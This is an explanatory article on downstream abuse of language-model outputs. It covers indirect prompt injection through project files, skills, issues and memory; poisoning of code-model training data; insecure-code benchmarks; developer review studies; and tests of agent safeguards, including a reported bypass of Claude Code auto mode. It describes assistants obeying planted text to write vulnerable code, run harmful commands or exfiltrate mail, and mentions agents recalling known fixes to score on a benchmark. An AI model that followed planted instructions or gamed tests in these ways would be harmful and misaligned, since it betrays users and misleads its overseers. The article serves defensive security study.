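# Attacker-shaped model outputs: vulnerable code, unsafe approvals and official-looking text

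## What is downstream abuse of model outputs?

Downstream abuse of model outputs is harm done when a person or program acts on language model output that an attacker has shaped. By influencing what the model reads or what it learns in training, the attacker can cause this harm without breaking into the victim's systems, because someone with proper access carries out the damaging step. For example, a developer adds flawed code to a product, a clerk approves a fraudulent payment, or an employee follows a policy that the company never wrote.

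Suppose a developer at an online shop asks a coding assistant, a language model built into their code editor, for a function that finds a customer's orders by surname. Before answering, the assistant reads other files in the project. One file came from an outside contributor, who included text favouring an unsafe way of querying the database. The assistant returns a function that finds the right orders and passes the shop's tests, which use only ordinary surnames. But the function also pastes whatever a visitor types straight into a database command, so a visitor who types a command instead of a surname may be able to read or delete the shop's records. The developer skims the code, sees that it works and merges it into the shared codebase.

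The shop is made up, but real coding assistants collect files this way. *XOXO* (2025) examined the network traffic of leading assistants and found that they automatically gather snippets from a project and send them to the model as one flat string, without marking who wrote each part.

### The five links

Cases of downstream abuse differ a good deal on the surface, but they share a chain:

1. The attacker's text reaches the model.
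2. The model follows it.
3. The output looks ordinary.
4. Someone acts on the output.
5. No later check stops it.

The attacker needs all five to hold. A defender needs to break only one, though it has to be one that the defender controls.

To get text to the model, an attacker must put it somewhere the model will later read. A model's context is all the text it has when it answers, including files, web pages and the results of tools. In the shop's case, the context held the developer's request, some of the shop's own code and the contributor's file, but the developer had typed only the request. Attackers can easily find places to write. *How Agentic AI Coding Assistants Become the Attacker's Shell* (Liu, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) lists project files, connected services such as inboxes and chat channels, and the "skills" that developers download to teach an assistant a task. Anyone with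 a text file and a week-old account on GitHub, the code-sharing site, can publish a skill, and nobody reviews it for security. The paper cites a scan of 3,984 skills by the security company Snyk, which found critical security issues in 13.4% of them and confirmed a smaller number as malicious.

Indirect prompt injection means planting instructions in material that a model will later read while working for someone else. For instance, a web page might contain a line instructing any model that summarises it to recommend one supplier over the others. The attacker never talks to the model; an innocent user's request brings the text in. *Not what you've signed up for* (2023), an early paper on the attack, demonstrated it on Bing Chat, Microsoft's search chatbot, and argued that attackers could now reach users remotely because applications were feeding models text retrieved from anywhere.

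An attacker can also shape a model's outputs more slowly by poisoning its training data, which means planting examples that teach the model to behave as the attacker wants. Someone might publish a large amount of sample code that protects passwords with a broken cipher, in the hope that a model trained on it will suggest that cipher to strangers. The attacker has to get the samples into the training set well ahead of time and usually cannot choose the victim. However, the learned behavior stays with the model in every project, and a developer who searches the project's files for planted text will find none. Injected text normally stops working once someone deletes it, but it can last longer if it enters an assistant's long-term memory. *Agentic Security* (Sotiropoulos, 2026) describes an attack on Google's Gemini in which crafted text entered the assistant's memory and was still affecting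 its answers weeks later.

Planted text helps an attacker only if the model follows it. The attacker relies on the fact that language models receive the developer's request, the project files and anything fetched from the web as one stream of tokens, the word fragments that models process. Liu and colleagues call this an architectural flaw, because no structural boundary separates instructions from material that the model should only read. Planted text is hard to filter out because developers want an assistant to pick up a project's conventions from its files, and planted text can look just like a convention. Models do not always comply (success rates ranged from 41% to 84% in Liu and colleagues' tests of two assistants), but an attacker whose file is in a popular project gets many tries.

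The output must then look ordinary, which means doing what the user asked as well as what the attacker wanted, because a function that fails gets rewritten. Security flaws suit this requirement well because code that contains them can still work perfectly for an honest user. The public Common Weakness Enumeration (CWE) gives a number to each type of security flaw in code, which it calls a weakness. The shop's flaw, SQL injection, is CWE-89. *NameTrap* (2026), a study of how attackers can steer coding agents, used four others, including CWE-327, the use of broken or risky cryptography, and CWE-502, the loading of untrusted data in a form that can run as code.

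A planted flaw also looks ordinary because models write flawed code without any help from attackers. *Hidden in the Comments* (2026), which tested planted text on ten open-weight models, therefore also ran 700 everyday Python tasks with no malicious text, as a baseline for measuring how many weaknesses the attack added. A reviewer in a real project has only one function to look at and no baseline. Even a reviewer who spots the flaw will probably assume the model made an ordinary mistake and fix it without asking where it came from, leaving the planted file in place.

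At the fourth link, the attacker needs a recipient with authority that the attacker lacks. In software, that is often whoever approves a pull request, a proposed code change that a developer submits with a description for review before it is merged. The shop's developer might have opened one titled "Add order lookup by surname", and a colleague might have approved it after reading the title and seeing that the tests passed. The recipient can also be a program. Many coding agents, assistants that edit files and run commands themselves, have a setting that lets them act without asking. When it is on, the fourth link holds automatically. Switching it off gives only partial protection. Liu and colleagues report that attacks could still succeed on assistants with no direct terminal access, because the harmful instruction went into source code that a developer would later run during normal work.

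When a person receives the output, automation bias helps the attacker. This is the tendency to accept a machine's advice and miss what it fails to flag. A reviewer who would have read a junior colleague's database query line by line may see an assistant's note that the change raises no security concerns and move on, assuming the check has been done. In *Artificial Intelligence Overreliance*, the Isle of Man Cyber Security Centre warns against assuming that "the AI checked it" when it may not have.

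Last, every remaining check has to be missing or designed to catch something else. Static analysis tools automatically check source code for flaws without running it. A common rule flags any database query that a program builds by joining pieces of text, and it would very likely have caught the shop's function if the shop had been using it. Static analysis can't catch a payment to the wrong supplier or an invented expenses rule. Those need other checks, such as calling the supplier or reading the signed policy.

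Readers can easily mistake a rate measured at one link for a rate of harm. For example, if planted text changed the code in half of all attempts and reviewers let through half of the altered code, only a quarter of attempts would reach the last check. These figures are invented, but the same arithmetic applies to most published attack rates, which are usually measured only up to the second or third link.

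### Jailbreaks, data theft and plain mistakes

In a jailbreak, the user is an attacker who words a request so that the model produces what its developers trained it to refuse, and the person who reads the output is the one who wanted it. In downstream abuse, the user has normally asked for something innocent, but the distinction depends on who is harmed more than on who writes the prompt. OWASP's *LLM05:2025 Improper Output Handling*, an entry in a widely used list of security risks, includes a case in which an attacker manipulates a marketing tool into putting a malicious script in its email templates, and the script then runs in the recipients' email programs. This case counts as downstream abuse because other people's software acted on the output, even though the attacker prompted the model directly.

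Data theft can begin with the same two links and then succeed without anyone believing, approving or even reading the output. Sotiropoulos gives an example based on EchoLeak, a flaw in Microsoft's Copilot assistant. An attacker sends a company an email containing hidden instructions. When an employee later asks Copilot to summarise the thread, the assistant sends earlier messages and attachments out of the company. Limiting what the assistant can read and where it can send data would help more than better review of its outputs, which would do little to prevent this kind of theft.

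Ordinary model error has no attacker. OWASP's *LLM09:2025 Misinformation* describes a company that offers a medical chatbot without ensuring its accuracy, harms patients and loses a lawsuit, though nobody acted with malice. For a patient, or for a shop with a leaking database, the damage may be the same whether or not there was an attacker. But an attacker can choose where to put a flaw and knows from the start what to look for, whereas an accidental flaw turns up in a random place and somebody has to discover it.

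Models sometimes recommend software packages that do not exist. OWASP describes attackers who find out which names come up often and publish malicious packages under them. This falls just outside downstream abuse as defined here, because the attacker exploits the model's mistake without shaping its output. Checking a package's origin before installing it gives developers protection whether or not an attacker shaped the recommendation.

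### How OWASP classifies it

OWASP, the Open Worldwide Application Security Project, is an online community under a nonprofit foundation that publishes free security guidance. Its "Top 10" lists have become a common baseline for security programmes, as Microsoft's *Addressing the OWASP Top 10 Risks in Agentic AI* notes. Two of these lists cover downstream abuse, though neither has a category by that name. One list is for applications that use a language model as a component, and the other is for agents, where the model can act through tools.

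In the first list, improper output handling means that an application fails to check and clean the model's output before passing it to other components. The fault lies in the surrounding software. OWASP advises developers to treat the model like any other user and to check its responses accordingly. In the same list, OWASP defines misinformation as "false or misleading information that appears credible" and links it to overreliance, in which users trust generated content too much and fail to verify it. Improper output handling is meant to cover the checks on an output before it is passed on, while overreliance covers dependence on the output being correct. The two overlap for generated code, since OWASP discusses insecure code under both headings.

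The closest match is ASI09, human-agent trust exploitation, the ninth entry in the agent list that OWASP published in December 2025 as its 2026 edition. Sotiropoulos, Katz and Del Rosario (2025), in *OWASP Top 10 for Agentic Applications*, describe it as confident, polished explanations that misled human operators into approving harmful actions. In the example in Sotiropoulos's slides, an attacker poisons an entry in an agent's memory, the agent reports that a supplier payment is safe because it has verified the policy requirements, and a finance operator approves the fraudulent payment.

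| OWASP category | Number | Who or what acts on the output | Example |
|---|---|---|---|
| Improper output handling | LLM05 in 2025, LLM10 in 2026 | Mostly a program | An application runs a database query from the model without checking it |
| Misinformation | LLM09 in 2025, LLM07 in 2026 | A person, a workflow or an agent | A developer adopts an insecure library on the model's suggestion |
| Human-agent trust exploitation | ASI09 in the 2026 agent list | A person with power to approve | A finance operator approves a fraudulent payment |

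Only ASI09 requires an attacker. The other two entries also cover accidents, and the attacks themselves are listed separately, as prompt injection and as data and model poisoning. A security team that files the shop's flaw under one entry will therefore record only part of what happened. The definitions have also broadened because of the model's wider role. In the 2026 edition, misinformation covers output credible enough to influence an automated workflow or an agent's action, as well as a human decision, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *Prompt Injection Remains Biggest LLM Risk, Despite Limited Incidents*.

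That edition, which OWASP (2026) released in August, was the first to test practitioners' opinions against a record of incidents. According to Invicti's *OWASP LLM Top 10 2026* (2026), a vote carried three-quarters of the weight, and 7,714 incidents from public vulnerability databases carried the rest. Voters put prompt injection first, but on incidents alone it would have missed the top ten. Misinformation ranked near the bottom of the vote and near the top of the incident record, though that count does not separate attacks from honest errors. OWASP explains the low incident count for prompt injection by saying that teams defend hard against it, so few clean exploits reach a public database. That may well be right, but a low count cannot prove it, and downstream abuse may simply be recorded as an ordinary vulnerability. If the shop's flaw came to light, the database entry would probably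 describe an SQL injection in an order page, and nobody would have had a reason to look for the contributor's file.

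## How secure is generated code when nobody attacks, and do developers notice its flaws?

Coding assistants write insecure code so often without being attacked that a planted flaw would be one of many. The measured rate depends on what researchers ask for and what they count as a flaw. In a September 2026 test of security-sensitive tasks, the top-scoring model left a known flaw in 57% of its working code. A scanner found a weakness in about 12% of files that developers had published on GitHub by early 2024. Developers could catch these flaws in review, but in the studies so far, few looked for them.

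### Flaw rates in tests

The best-known early figure is from 2021, when Pearce and colleagues found vulnerabilities in about 40% of the code that GitHub Copilot wrote for high-risk scenarios. Copilot was then a new tool for completing snippets, and its model had little in common with today's.

Even so, Veracode's *2026 GenAI Code Security Report* (2026) found a similar rate for much newer models, with roughly 44% of code-generation tasks producing a risky vulnerability. Veracode tested 11 new models on 80 tasks. On average, 56% of the results were secure, against 55% in the company's first report. OpenAI's GPT-5.5 did best at 68%, and six of the eleven models scored between 50% and 53%. Veracode sells code scanning, so it benefits when customers worry about generated code, but academic groups have found vulnerability rates at least as high.

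Those groups have mostly moved from snippets to whole projects. Zhao, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Is Vibe Coding Safe?*, introduced SusVibes, a set of 186 feature requests for open-source Python projects. For each request, they found a change that had fixed a real vulnerability, went back to the version before the fix and removed the feature. A coding agent then had to write the feature again from a description of what it should do, plus a general reminder to consider security. One set of tests checked that the feature worked, and another checked that the old vulnerability had not come back. Claude 4 Sonnet, running in the SWE-agent framework, produced working code in 57.0% of tasks and code that was both working and secure in 11.8%, so about four in five of its working solutions had the vulnerability.

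One task was a password-checking function in Django, a popular web framework. The agent's version worked, but it returned at once when an account had no usable password. The secure version runs a dummy check so that every reply takes about the same time. With the agent's version, an attacker who times the replies can work out which usernames exist, and ordinary tests of a login page would never show this flaw.

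*BaxBench* (2025) gave models 392 tasks that involved building the server side of a web application from scratch. The best model, OpenAI's o1, got 62% of them right. On average, the researchers could exploit about half of the correct programs that each model wrote, according to the *BaxBench* abstract.

Newer models do better. Endor Labs, a company that sells security tools for coding agents, runs an adapted version of SusVibes on each new generation. Haynes (2026) reports in *Better models are making agent patch review more expensive, not less* that Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.1 produced working code in 87.2% of tasks and working, secure code in 37.4%. The corresponding rates for OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra were 82.1% and 34.1%. The highest secure score on Endor Labs' *AI Coding Agent Security Benchmark* was 24% in the spring, so progress has been fast. Even so, 89 of Fable 5.1's 156 working patches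 contained the flaw.

The fixes in these projects are public, so an agent could score well by finding or remembering them. Compagna (2026), in *GPT-6 Astra on Codex*, says that Endor Labs inspects suspicious runs and removes credit when the agent copied or recalled the known fix. Endor Labs removed credit 17 times for Fable 5.1 and never for GPT-6 Astra. Compagna gives Fable 5.1's secure rate as 36.9% instead of 37.4%, a difference of one patch.

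In October, Wu, Ge and colleagues (2026) published *Last Secure Code Benchmark*, a set of 450 tasks in seven languages, built from 150 real vulnerabilities. The task descriptions never mention security. Six agents produced working code in 73.6% to 91.3% of tasks, but the best of them, Claude Fable 5, produced code that was both working and secure in only 25.1%. Endor Labs had measured the same model at 19.6%. The two groups used different projects and tests, so their rough agreement makes it less likely that either result is a quirk of one test set.

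In another study, Ilya Kabanov tested four models, including Claude Opus 4.8 and GPT-5.5. *AI coding models make working code, not secure code* (Lagonsin, 2026) reports that the models solved 83% to 95% of tasks but gave answers that were both working and secure in only 24% to 36%. The security company Checkmarx funded the study but says it did not design the tests or influence the conclusions.

| Test | Model | Working code | Working and secure | Secure share of working code |
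|---|---|---|---|---|
| Veracode, short tasks | Average | Not reported; nearly all had valid syntax | Not reported | 56% of all outputs |
| *BaxBench*, new applications | Best model for working code; average for security | 62% | Not reported | About half |
| Zhao and colleagues, existing projects | Claude 4 Sonnet | 57.0% | 11.8% | 21% |
| Lagonsin, on Kabanov's mixed tasks | Four models of 2026 | 83–95% | 24–36% | A quarter to a third |
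| Haynes, existing projects | Claude Fable 5.1 | 87.2% | 37.4% | 43% |
| Wu and colleagues, existing projects | Claude Fable 5 | 73.6–91.3% across six agents | 25.1% | 27–34% |

### Why the figures differ

The figures differ partly because they are calculated differently. Veracode's 56% is the share of outputs without the flaw, whether or not the code works. Most of the academic figures count only code that both works and is secure, so a model that often writes broken code scores badly even if its working code is secure. The last column of the table removes most of this effect, which narrows the gap between Veracode and the others.

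The choice of tasks probably matters more. In *Security Vulnerabilities in AI-Generated Code*, Schreiber and Tippe (2025) looked at ordinary work. In February 2024 they searched GitHub for files with a comment crediting an AI tool, which was ChatGPT in over 90% of cases. They then ran CodeQL, a static analysis tool, on the Python, JavaScript and TypeScript files. Of the 7,117 files they could analyse, 861 (12.1%) had at least one weakness with a CWE number. The rate for Python alone was higher, between 16% and 19% depending on the AI tool. Some later work, including Surikov's *Securing AI-Generated Code* (2026), gives the 12.1% as a Python figure, but it covers all three languages.

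Surikov's own experiment shows how much the choice of tasks matters. He gave four recent Claude models 26 short Python tasks, each written so that a careless answer would contain a particular weakness, and scanned the results with CodeQL and a second tool. The scanners found nothing wrong in 54.4% of first drafts from the best model, Opus 4.8, and in 30.6% from the weakest, Haiku 4.5. They therefore flagged roughly half to two-thirds of the drafts from these newer models, compared with less than a fifth of the Python files on GitHub. The second scanner explains some of the difference. The rest is more likely to come from the tasks than from models getting so much worse in two years, because every one of Surikov's tasks involves something like a password, a database or a stranger's file, and a lot of ordinary code does not.

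The GitHub figure is a rough guide. Schreiber and Tippe treated all code below a comment crediting an AI tool as that tool's work, but the first flaw typically came 43 lines below the comment, so people may have written some of the flawed lines. Students are probably more likely than professionals to credit ChatGPT in a comment. The figure also predates the coding agents that many developers now use.

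None of these tests shows that models write less secure code than people do. Every SusVibes task comes from a case where a human programmer's first version was vulnerable, so the original developers would score zero on security. *Security of LLM-generated Code* (Morkonda, Selim and Assal, 2026) cites a direct comparison by Asare and colleagues in which models were about as secure as human developers, with small differences between types of flaw.

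An average can also hide large differences between flaws. In Veracode's tests, models avoided SQL injection 83% of the time and weak cryptography 87% of the time. They avoided cross-site scripting, in which a visitor's text runs as code in other people's browsers, only 15% of the time, and log injection, in which a visitor can forge entries in a system's log, only 12% of the time. A test's average therefore depends heavily on which flaws it includes. Results also vary by programming language. *Veracode Finds AI-Generated Code Still Struggles With Security* (Underhill, 2026) gives secure rates of 63% for Python and 30% for Java. The online shop's flaw was an SQL injection, which models now usually avoid, so it would have stood out a little more than a cross-site scripting flaw.

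Studies also differ in how they decide what counts as a flaw. The repository tests attack the finished program, so a successful attack shows a real flaw, but they cover only flaws that someone thought to test for. A scanner checks for more kinds of flaw but also reports some problems that nobody could exploit. Formal verification tries to prove mathematically that a flaw is absent. The loosest method is to ask a model. Kahn and Hastings (2026), in *Security Vulnerability Patterns in AI-Generated Code*, had Claude Code review nine short office scripts and told it to list no more than five vulnerabilities in each. It listed the maximum for every script, 45 in total. After merging duplicates, they had 17 kinds, including dead code and overly broad error handling, which many security teams would not call vulnerabilities. Their finding that every script was exploitable may be true, but the review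 is poor evidence for it because Claude Code reached the limit every time.

Existing code in a project also affects how often agents write secure code. In *Coding Agents Propagate Vulnerabilities in Code Bases*, Sun, Mündler-Sasahara and colleagues (2026) gave agents the same task in two versions of a project that differed only in whether similar code elsewhere in the project was secure. They used 20 such pairs from real C and C++ projects, all involving memory safety, which means keeping a program from reading or writing outside the memory it should use. With insecure code nearby, agents wrote secure code 35.4 percentage points less often on average. The five models included Claude Opus 5.5 and GPT-6 Astra. In a second experiment, three of the models built new web applications next to insecure ones, and they wrote secure code only 3.4 points less often than with no neighbouring applications.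 Sun and colleagues did not study deliberately planted insecure code, but they note that an attacker could exploit the same mechanism.

When Sun and colleagues asked the agents to review their own vulnerable code, the agents identified the flaw in 69.9% of cases. According to Lagonsin, Kabanov also found that models sometimes named the right defence in their planning notes but left it out of the code. Telling a model to follow good security practice raised the secure rate by only 1 to 8 points on repository tasks. Making it first write down how an attacker might misuse the feature brought the rate to 43–49%, and adding a security review afterwards brought it to 47–56%. These extra steps used four to five times as much computing as writing the code alone.

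A high natural flaw rate makes attacks hard to recognise. Suppose, for illustration, that an attacker plants flaws in 10 of 1,000 working changes to security-sensitive code, and 57% of the other changes are flawed anyway. A reviewer who caught every flaw would find about 574 flawed changes, and fewer than 2% of them would be the attacker's. Even with a natural rate of 12%, the attacker's share would be only about 8%. As long as attacks are much rarer than mistakes, a team that investigates every flaw as a possible attack will mostly find mistakes.

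### Experiments with developers

All of this would matter less if developers reliably spotted the flaws. The main experiments on that question date from 2023, and they disagree.

Perry and colleagues (2023), in *Do Users Write More Insecure Code with AI Assistants?*, gave 47 people security-related programming tasks, including encrypting a message and querying a database. Some had an assistant based on OpenAI's Codex model. People with the assistant wrote less secure code than those without it and were more likely to believe that their code was secure. Assistant users who trusted it less and put more effort into their prompts tended to write more secure code.

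Sandoval and colleagues (2023), in *Lost at C*, got a milder result. They asked 58 student programmers to write a shopping-list program in C, a language in which programmers manage memory by hand. Students with an AI assistant produced critical security bugs at a rate no more than 10% higher than students without one. In later papers, Morkonda and colleagues summarise this result as no significant difference, while Schreiber and Tippe say the assisted students did better. The 10% figure is an upper limit, so it rules out a large increase in bugs but not a small one.

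In the third experiment, which comes closest of the three to downstream abuse, the assistant was under an attacker's influence. Oh and colleagues (2023) had 30 professional developers complete three programming tasks in *Poisoned ChatGPT Finds Work for Idle Hands*. Some used a ChatGPT-like tool that the researchers had poisoned to suggest insecure code. These developers put insecure code into their programs more often than those who used a code-completion tool or no tool.

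Differences between the tasks explain much of the disagreement. Encrypting a message safely requires knowing which method to choose, and someone who doesn't know is unlikely to notice that the assistant chose badly. In C, students make plenty of memory bugs without help, so an assistant has less room to make things worse. For much the same reason, Morkonda and colleagues doubt that the C result would carry over to other languages and tasks. In the third experiment, the tool was poisoned to produce flaws, so participants who accepted its suggestion unchanged failed. The form of the help may also matter, because a chatbot can write a whole function at once, while a completion tool offers a few lines that developers have to fit into their own code. With only 30 to 58 participants in each study, chance could also account for some of the differences.

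Perry's participants struggled with encryption and database queries, which are close to the two areas where Veracode now finds models strongest. The same experiment might well have better results with a 2026 model. But the developer's role has changed too. Sun and colleagues cite a 2026 survey of more than 15,000 professional developers in which 68% used coding agents at work every day. An agent can write a whole feature across several files, stopping only to ask permission for some commands, and its user may not see the code until it is finished.

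### From writing to reviewing

Bappy, Hossain and colleagues (2026) studied how this affects developers' thinking about security in *From Preventive to Reactive*. They interviewed 15 professional software engineers, then watched 14 of them work with Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro. The engineers came from three cohorts: those who started work before tools based on language models were widely available, those who started as the tools were spreading in 2022 and 2023, and those who both trained and started work with them. Each engineer chose to add a feature, set up a new project or fix a bug. All the tasks involved security, though none mentioned it. The feature, for example, let users update their profiles, and a careless version would also let them edit other users' profiles.

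Only two of the 14 caught a security problem that the task had not pointed out. One read the profile code and immediately saw that it took the user's identity from the request, which would let a visitor impersonate anyone. The other finished a bug fix, asked the assistant whether any security concerns remained, and learned of a risk he had not considered. The other 12 either did not check for security or said they were happy with code that still had security flaws. In most places, Bappy and colleagues say that none of the 14 mentioned security in their opening prompts, but in one place they say that 12 left it out.

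The engineers knew about the risks. In the interview just before the coding session, they had talked about security, and several had described flaws they had caught in AI-generated code. Many said they treated the assistant like a junior colleague whose work needs checking. One warned that "code can look correct but still be insecure". Bappy and colleagues conclude that these developers still think about security, but later in the job. A developer who writes a database query by hand has to decide how to insert the customer's surname, which is a natural time to consider what a hostile visitor might type. With an assistant, the developer describes what the query should find, and the generated code determines how the surname is inserted. The developer can still question this during review, but by then the code works, there is another task to do, and nothing on the screen marks the relevant line.

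Experience did not obviously help. The two engineers who caught something came from different cohorts, and the misses were spread across all three. With so few people, that is weak evidence that experience makes no difference. Two catches out of 14 is also consistent with a true rate anywhere from about 2% to 43%. The setting may have made people careless, and one participant said he would not have accepted the same result in his real job. But the interview had just reminded everyone of security, which should have made them more careful.

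Lyu, Tang and colleagues (2026) found a similar pattern in a larger survey, *Tab, Tab, Bug*. They asked 385 people, 241 of them professional developers, about editors that predict the next change and let the user accept it by pressing Tab. Of the respondents, 81.1% had noticed security problems in the suggestions, but only 12.3% said they explicitly checked suggested code for security. Another 32.0% said they skimmed suggestions or rarely looked at them closely. These figures are self-reported, and people usually describe their own habits too favorably. Lyu and colleagues also argue that good suggestions make the problem worse, because each one makes the next seem less worth reading.

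Careful review is also expensive. Haynes estimates that having a $100-an-hour engineer spend half an hour on each of Fable 5.1's 156 working patches would cost about $7,800, while producing the patches cost $672. Reviewing only some of them would save money, but reviewers couldn't use the test results to choose which ones, because all 156 had passed and only 67 were secure.

Reminders do seem to help people. In an experiment that Bappy and colleagues describe, Serafini and colleagues gave developers manipulated ChatGPT answers containing insecure code, such as MD5, an outdated way of scrambling passwords. Many developers trusted the answers and failed to check them properly, but fewer used the insecure code when they had security prompts and guidelines. Some of the engineers whom Bappy's team interviewed had developed similar habits without any suggestion from their employers or tools, such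 as keeping a security-minded prompt template or ending each task by asking the assistant what could still go wrong.

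## How can an attacker make a coding assistant write vulnerable code?

An attacker can make a coding assistant write vulnerable code by controlling text it reads, examples its model learns from, or software packages it recommends. Planting text takes the least effort and has some of the highest measured success rates. In a test of small open models, up to 92% of the resulting code contained a weakness. Current commercial agents resist planted text much better, but the main evidence for this comes from a test of harmful actions, not flawed code. Poisoning training data can take only 250 documents, but researchers have so far shown this only for behaviour much simpler than writing insecure code. Models also invent package names, and someone has already registered at least one of those names and published malware under it.

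### Planted text in the context

*Hidden in the Comments* tested ten open-weight models on 700 unfinished pieces of small web applications. The models were small by current standards, with between 3 and 13 billion parameters. Each file contained a code comment calling for an insecure implementation, and the model had to complete the code. Five automatic detectors then checked the completions for weaknesses. Depending on the model, 77.4% to 92.3% of completions had at least one weakness of medium severity or above, compared with 1.7% to 5.1% on a baseline of 700 everyday tasks.

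The detectors rated 86.2% to 91.0% of the flawed completions as high or critical severity, and SQL injection and cross-site scripting were the most common flaws. One detector used hand-written patterns that might have matched the planted comments too closely, so the researchers also calculated the rates of flawed completions without it. Eight models still produced weaknesses in about 62% to 79% of completions, and the other two did so in about 46% to 54%.

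The cause is the single stream of text described in the first section. The paper formalizes this by dividing the context into D, the text the developer wrote, and U, the untrusted text from elsewhere. The model samples its output from a probability distribution that depends on D ∪ U, the two combined. It receives an odd comment in the online shop's code without the project's history. A colleague could use that history to look up the comment's author and ask why an outside contributor was setting rules for database queries.

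The experiment included three pairs of models in which one was the instruction-tuned version of the other, meaning it had extra training to do what users ask. The tuned models wrote flawed code slightly less often, by 2.7, 3.7 and 8.1 percentage points, so the behaviour must already be present after the first stage of training. That makes sense, because a model trained only to continue text will tend to follow a comment describing some code with the code it describes. Model size made no clear difference within the range tested. Some researchers are trying to add the missing boundary by training models to rank instructions by source, or by labelling untrusted text before the model reads it, but this experiment did not test those defences.

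The 17- to 49-fold gap between the two conditions overstates the effect of the planted comments. Every attack task passed a visitor's input to something sensitive, such as a database query, while most of the everyday tasks offered little opportunity for a flaw. Models often write insecure code for security-sensitive tasks even without a planted comment, as the tests in the previous section showed. The detectors also counted any weakness of at least medium severity, even if it wasn't the one the comment called for. A cleaner experiment would use the same unfinished file twice and change only the comment.

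The experiment is also limited by its prompt, which told each model to complete the parts marked by such comments, so the planted instruction was effectively the task. In a real project, the developer would have asked for something else, and the attacker's text would have to influence how the assistant did it. The experiment also tested the models without the coding products built around them, which add their own instructions and sometimes filter suggestions. Its rates therefore describe what small models do when given an insecure instruction, before any screening of the output, which caught many but not all of the flaws.

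Agents that work on whole projects also read project memory files, which hold standing instructions and load at the start of every session. *Security Impact of Coding Agent's Memory Files* (2026) points out that a planted memory file could present the removal of defensive checks as an engineering convention, without mentioning a vulnerability. The agent might then write code that works but is vulnerable. According to the paper, no earlier study had planted such a file and tested the agent's code for both function and security. An attacker may not need an instruction, since Sun and colleagues found that agents wrote secure code much less often when similar code nearby was insecure.

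### Tests of deployed agents

In July 2026, Trajectory Labs, an outside company, tested complete coding agents against planted text. Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, commissioned the test and published the results in *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026). In auto mode, an automated check reviews each action in place of the user and blocks risky ones. OpenAI's Codex agent has a similar setting called Auto-review.

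Trajectory Labs ran each of the test's 72 scenarios ten times per model, making 720 attempts against each. An attempt counted as successful if it would have led the agent to do something irreversible and harmful, such as leaking sensitive data or committing financial fraud. No attempts succeeded against Claude Fable 5, Opus 5 or Sonnet 5 in auto mode, while 42 attempts (5.83%) succeeded against GPT-5.6 Sol with Auto-review.

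When Trajectory Labs ran the agents without these checks, the average attack success rate was 0.09% against the latest Claude models and 19.03% against GPT-5.6 Sol. Most of Claude's resistance in this test therefore came from the models themselves, while Auto-review prevented about 70% of the attacks that would otherwise have succeeded against GPT-5.6 Sol.

Anthropic had an interest in the result but did not see the scenarios beforehand. Trajectory Labs tuned the attacks on Claude Opus 4.7, so all the reported models faced attacks developed against a different model. Trajectory Labs also used its own browser connection, which lacked safeguards that OpenAI and Anthropic build into theirs. OpenAI had updated Auto-review by the time the results came out, and Anthropic notes that the update could change the results.

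Even with zero successes in 720 attempts, the true success rate could be as high as about 0.5% if every attempt were independent. But repeated runs of one scenario probably tend to end the same way. If they always did, there would in effect be only 72 tests, and the true rate could be as high as about 5%. A few weeks after the announcement, Willison (2026) reported in *Breaking Claude Code Opus 5 Auto Mode* that the security researcher Johann Rehberger had found an attack on auto mode that he said worked 80% of the time.

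The Trajectory Labs result is compatible with the high rates in *Hidden in the Comments* because the two studies measured different things. Auto mode looks for actions that are irreversible, destructive or aimed outside the user's environment. Adding a vulnerable function to the shop's order page is none of these, since the developer asked for the function, the agent wrote it in the right file, and anyone could undo the change. The automated check might well let it through. Auto mode also scans files and web pages for planted instructions, which could help, but a line that reads like an ordinary coding convention would be harder to recognise than a demand to send passwords to a stranger. The models also differed greatly, so nobody can work out from these two studies how often Claude or GPT-5.6 Sol would write a planted flaw.

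Attacks on deployed agents can also succeed much more often than in the Trajectory Labs test. *IssueTrojanBench and Malicious Issue Requests* (Vaughan, 2026) describes a July 2026 study in which Singh, Yang and Chen put malicious requests into issues, the task descriptions that developers assign to an agent. In 4,176 runs on Cursor, Claude Code and Codex Desktop, 66.5% of the requests got past every safeguard. Agents are supposed to carry out the issues they are assigned, so a request in an issue is less suspicious than a stray instruction on a web page. That probably explains some of the difference, though the studies also used different attacks and definitions of success.

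| Test | Where the attacker's text was | What counted as success | Success rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| *Hidden in the Comments*, ten small models | A comment in an unfinished file | Any weakness of medium severity or above | 77.4–92.3% |
| Liu and colleagues, Cursor and GitHub Copilot in 2025 | A shared file of coding rules | The assistant ran harmful commands | 41–84% |
| Vaughan, on IssueTrojanBench | An issue assigned to the agent | The request got past every safeguard | 66.5% |
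| Anthropic, on the Trajectory Labs test | Material that the agent's tools returned | An irreversible, harmful action | 0% for three Claude models, 5.83% for GPT-5.6 Sol |

### Poisoned training data

Coding models learn largely from public repositories, and each repository's owner can put anything in it. *You Autocomplete Me* (Schuster, Song and colleagues, 2020) showed how an attacker could use this against two code-completion systems, one based on GPT-2 and the other on Pythia, which Microsoft had used in its Visual Studio editor. The researchers either added specially prepared files to the training data or trained the finished model further on them. One aim was to make the systems suggest ECB, an insecure encryption mode that can reveal patterns in the original data.

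One attack on the GPT-2 system raised the chance that ECB was the top suggestion from 0% to 100%. Another, aimed at a single project, raised the chance to 73% inside that project, while the system almost never put ECB first elsewhere. The system's accuracy on other code hardly changed, so ordinary quality tests would have missed the attack. Programmers also choose ECB by mistake, which makes the suggestion look less suspicious.

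A company can scan its training files and discard the insecure ones. Aghakhani, Dai and colleagues (2023), in *TrojanPuzzle*, got around this by placing the poison in comments and documentation, which scanners usually ignore. They poisoned 0.2% of the data used to fine-tune (further train for a particular job) a model with 350 million parameters. For about 41% of relevant prompts, at least one of the model's ten suggestions was insecure, almost the same rate as when the poison was where scanners would look. A version that left part of the insecure code out of the training data reached 20%. These rates overstate the attacker's likely success, since a developer might choose one of the other suggestions. Yan, Wang and colleagues (2024), in *An LLM-Assisted Easy-to-Trigger Backdoor Attack on Code Completion Models*, showed that both poisoned examples and the code a poisoned model then wrote could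 escape the scanners and AI reviewers of the time.

These early experiments used small models, and larger ones are trained on far more text. Researchers had generally assumed that an attacker would need to control a fixed percentage of the training text, such as 0.1%. For a model trained on 260 billion tokens, that would mean 260 million poisoned tokens, or roughly 155,000 documents of 1,680 tokens each. On that assumption, a big enough training set would make the attack impractical.

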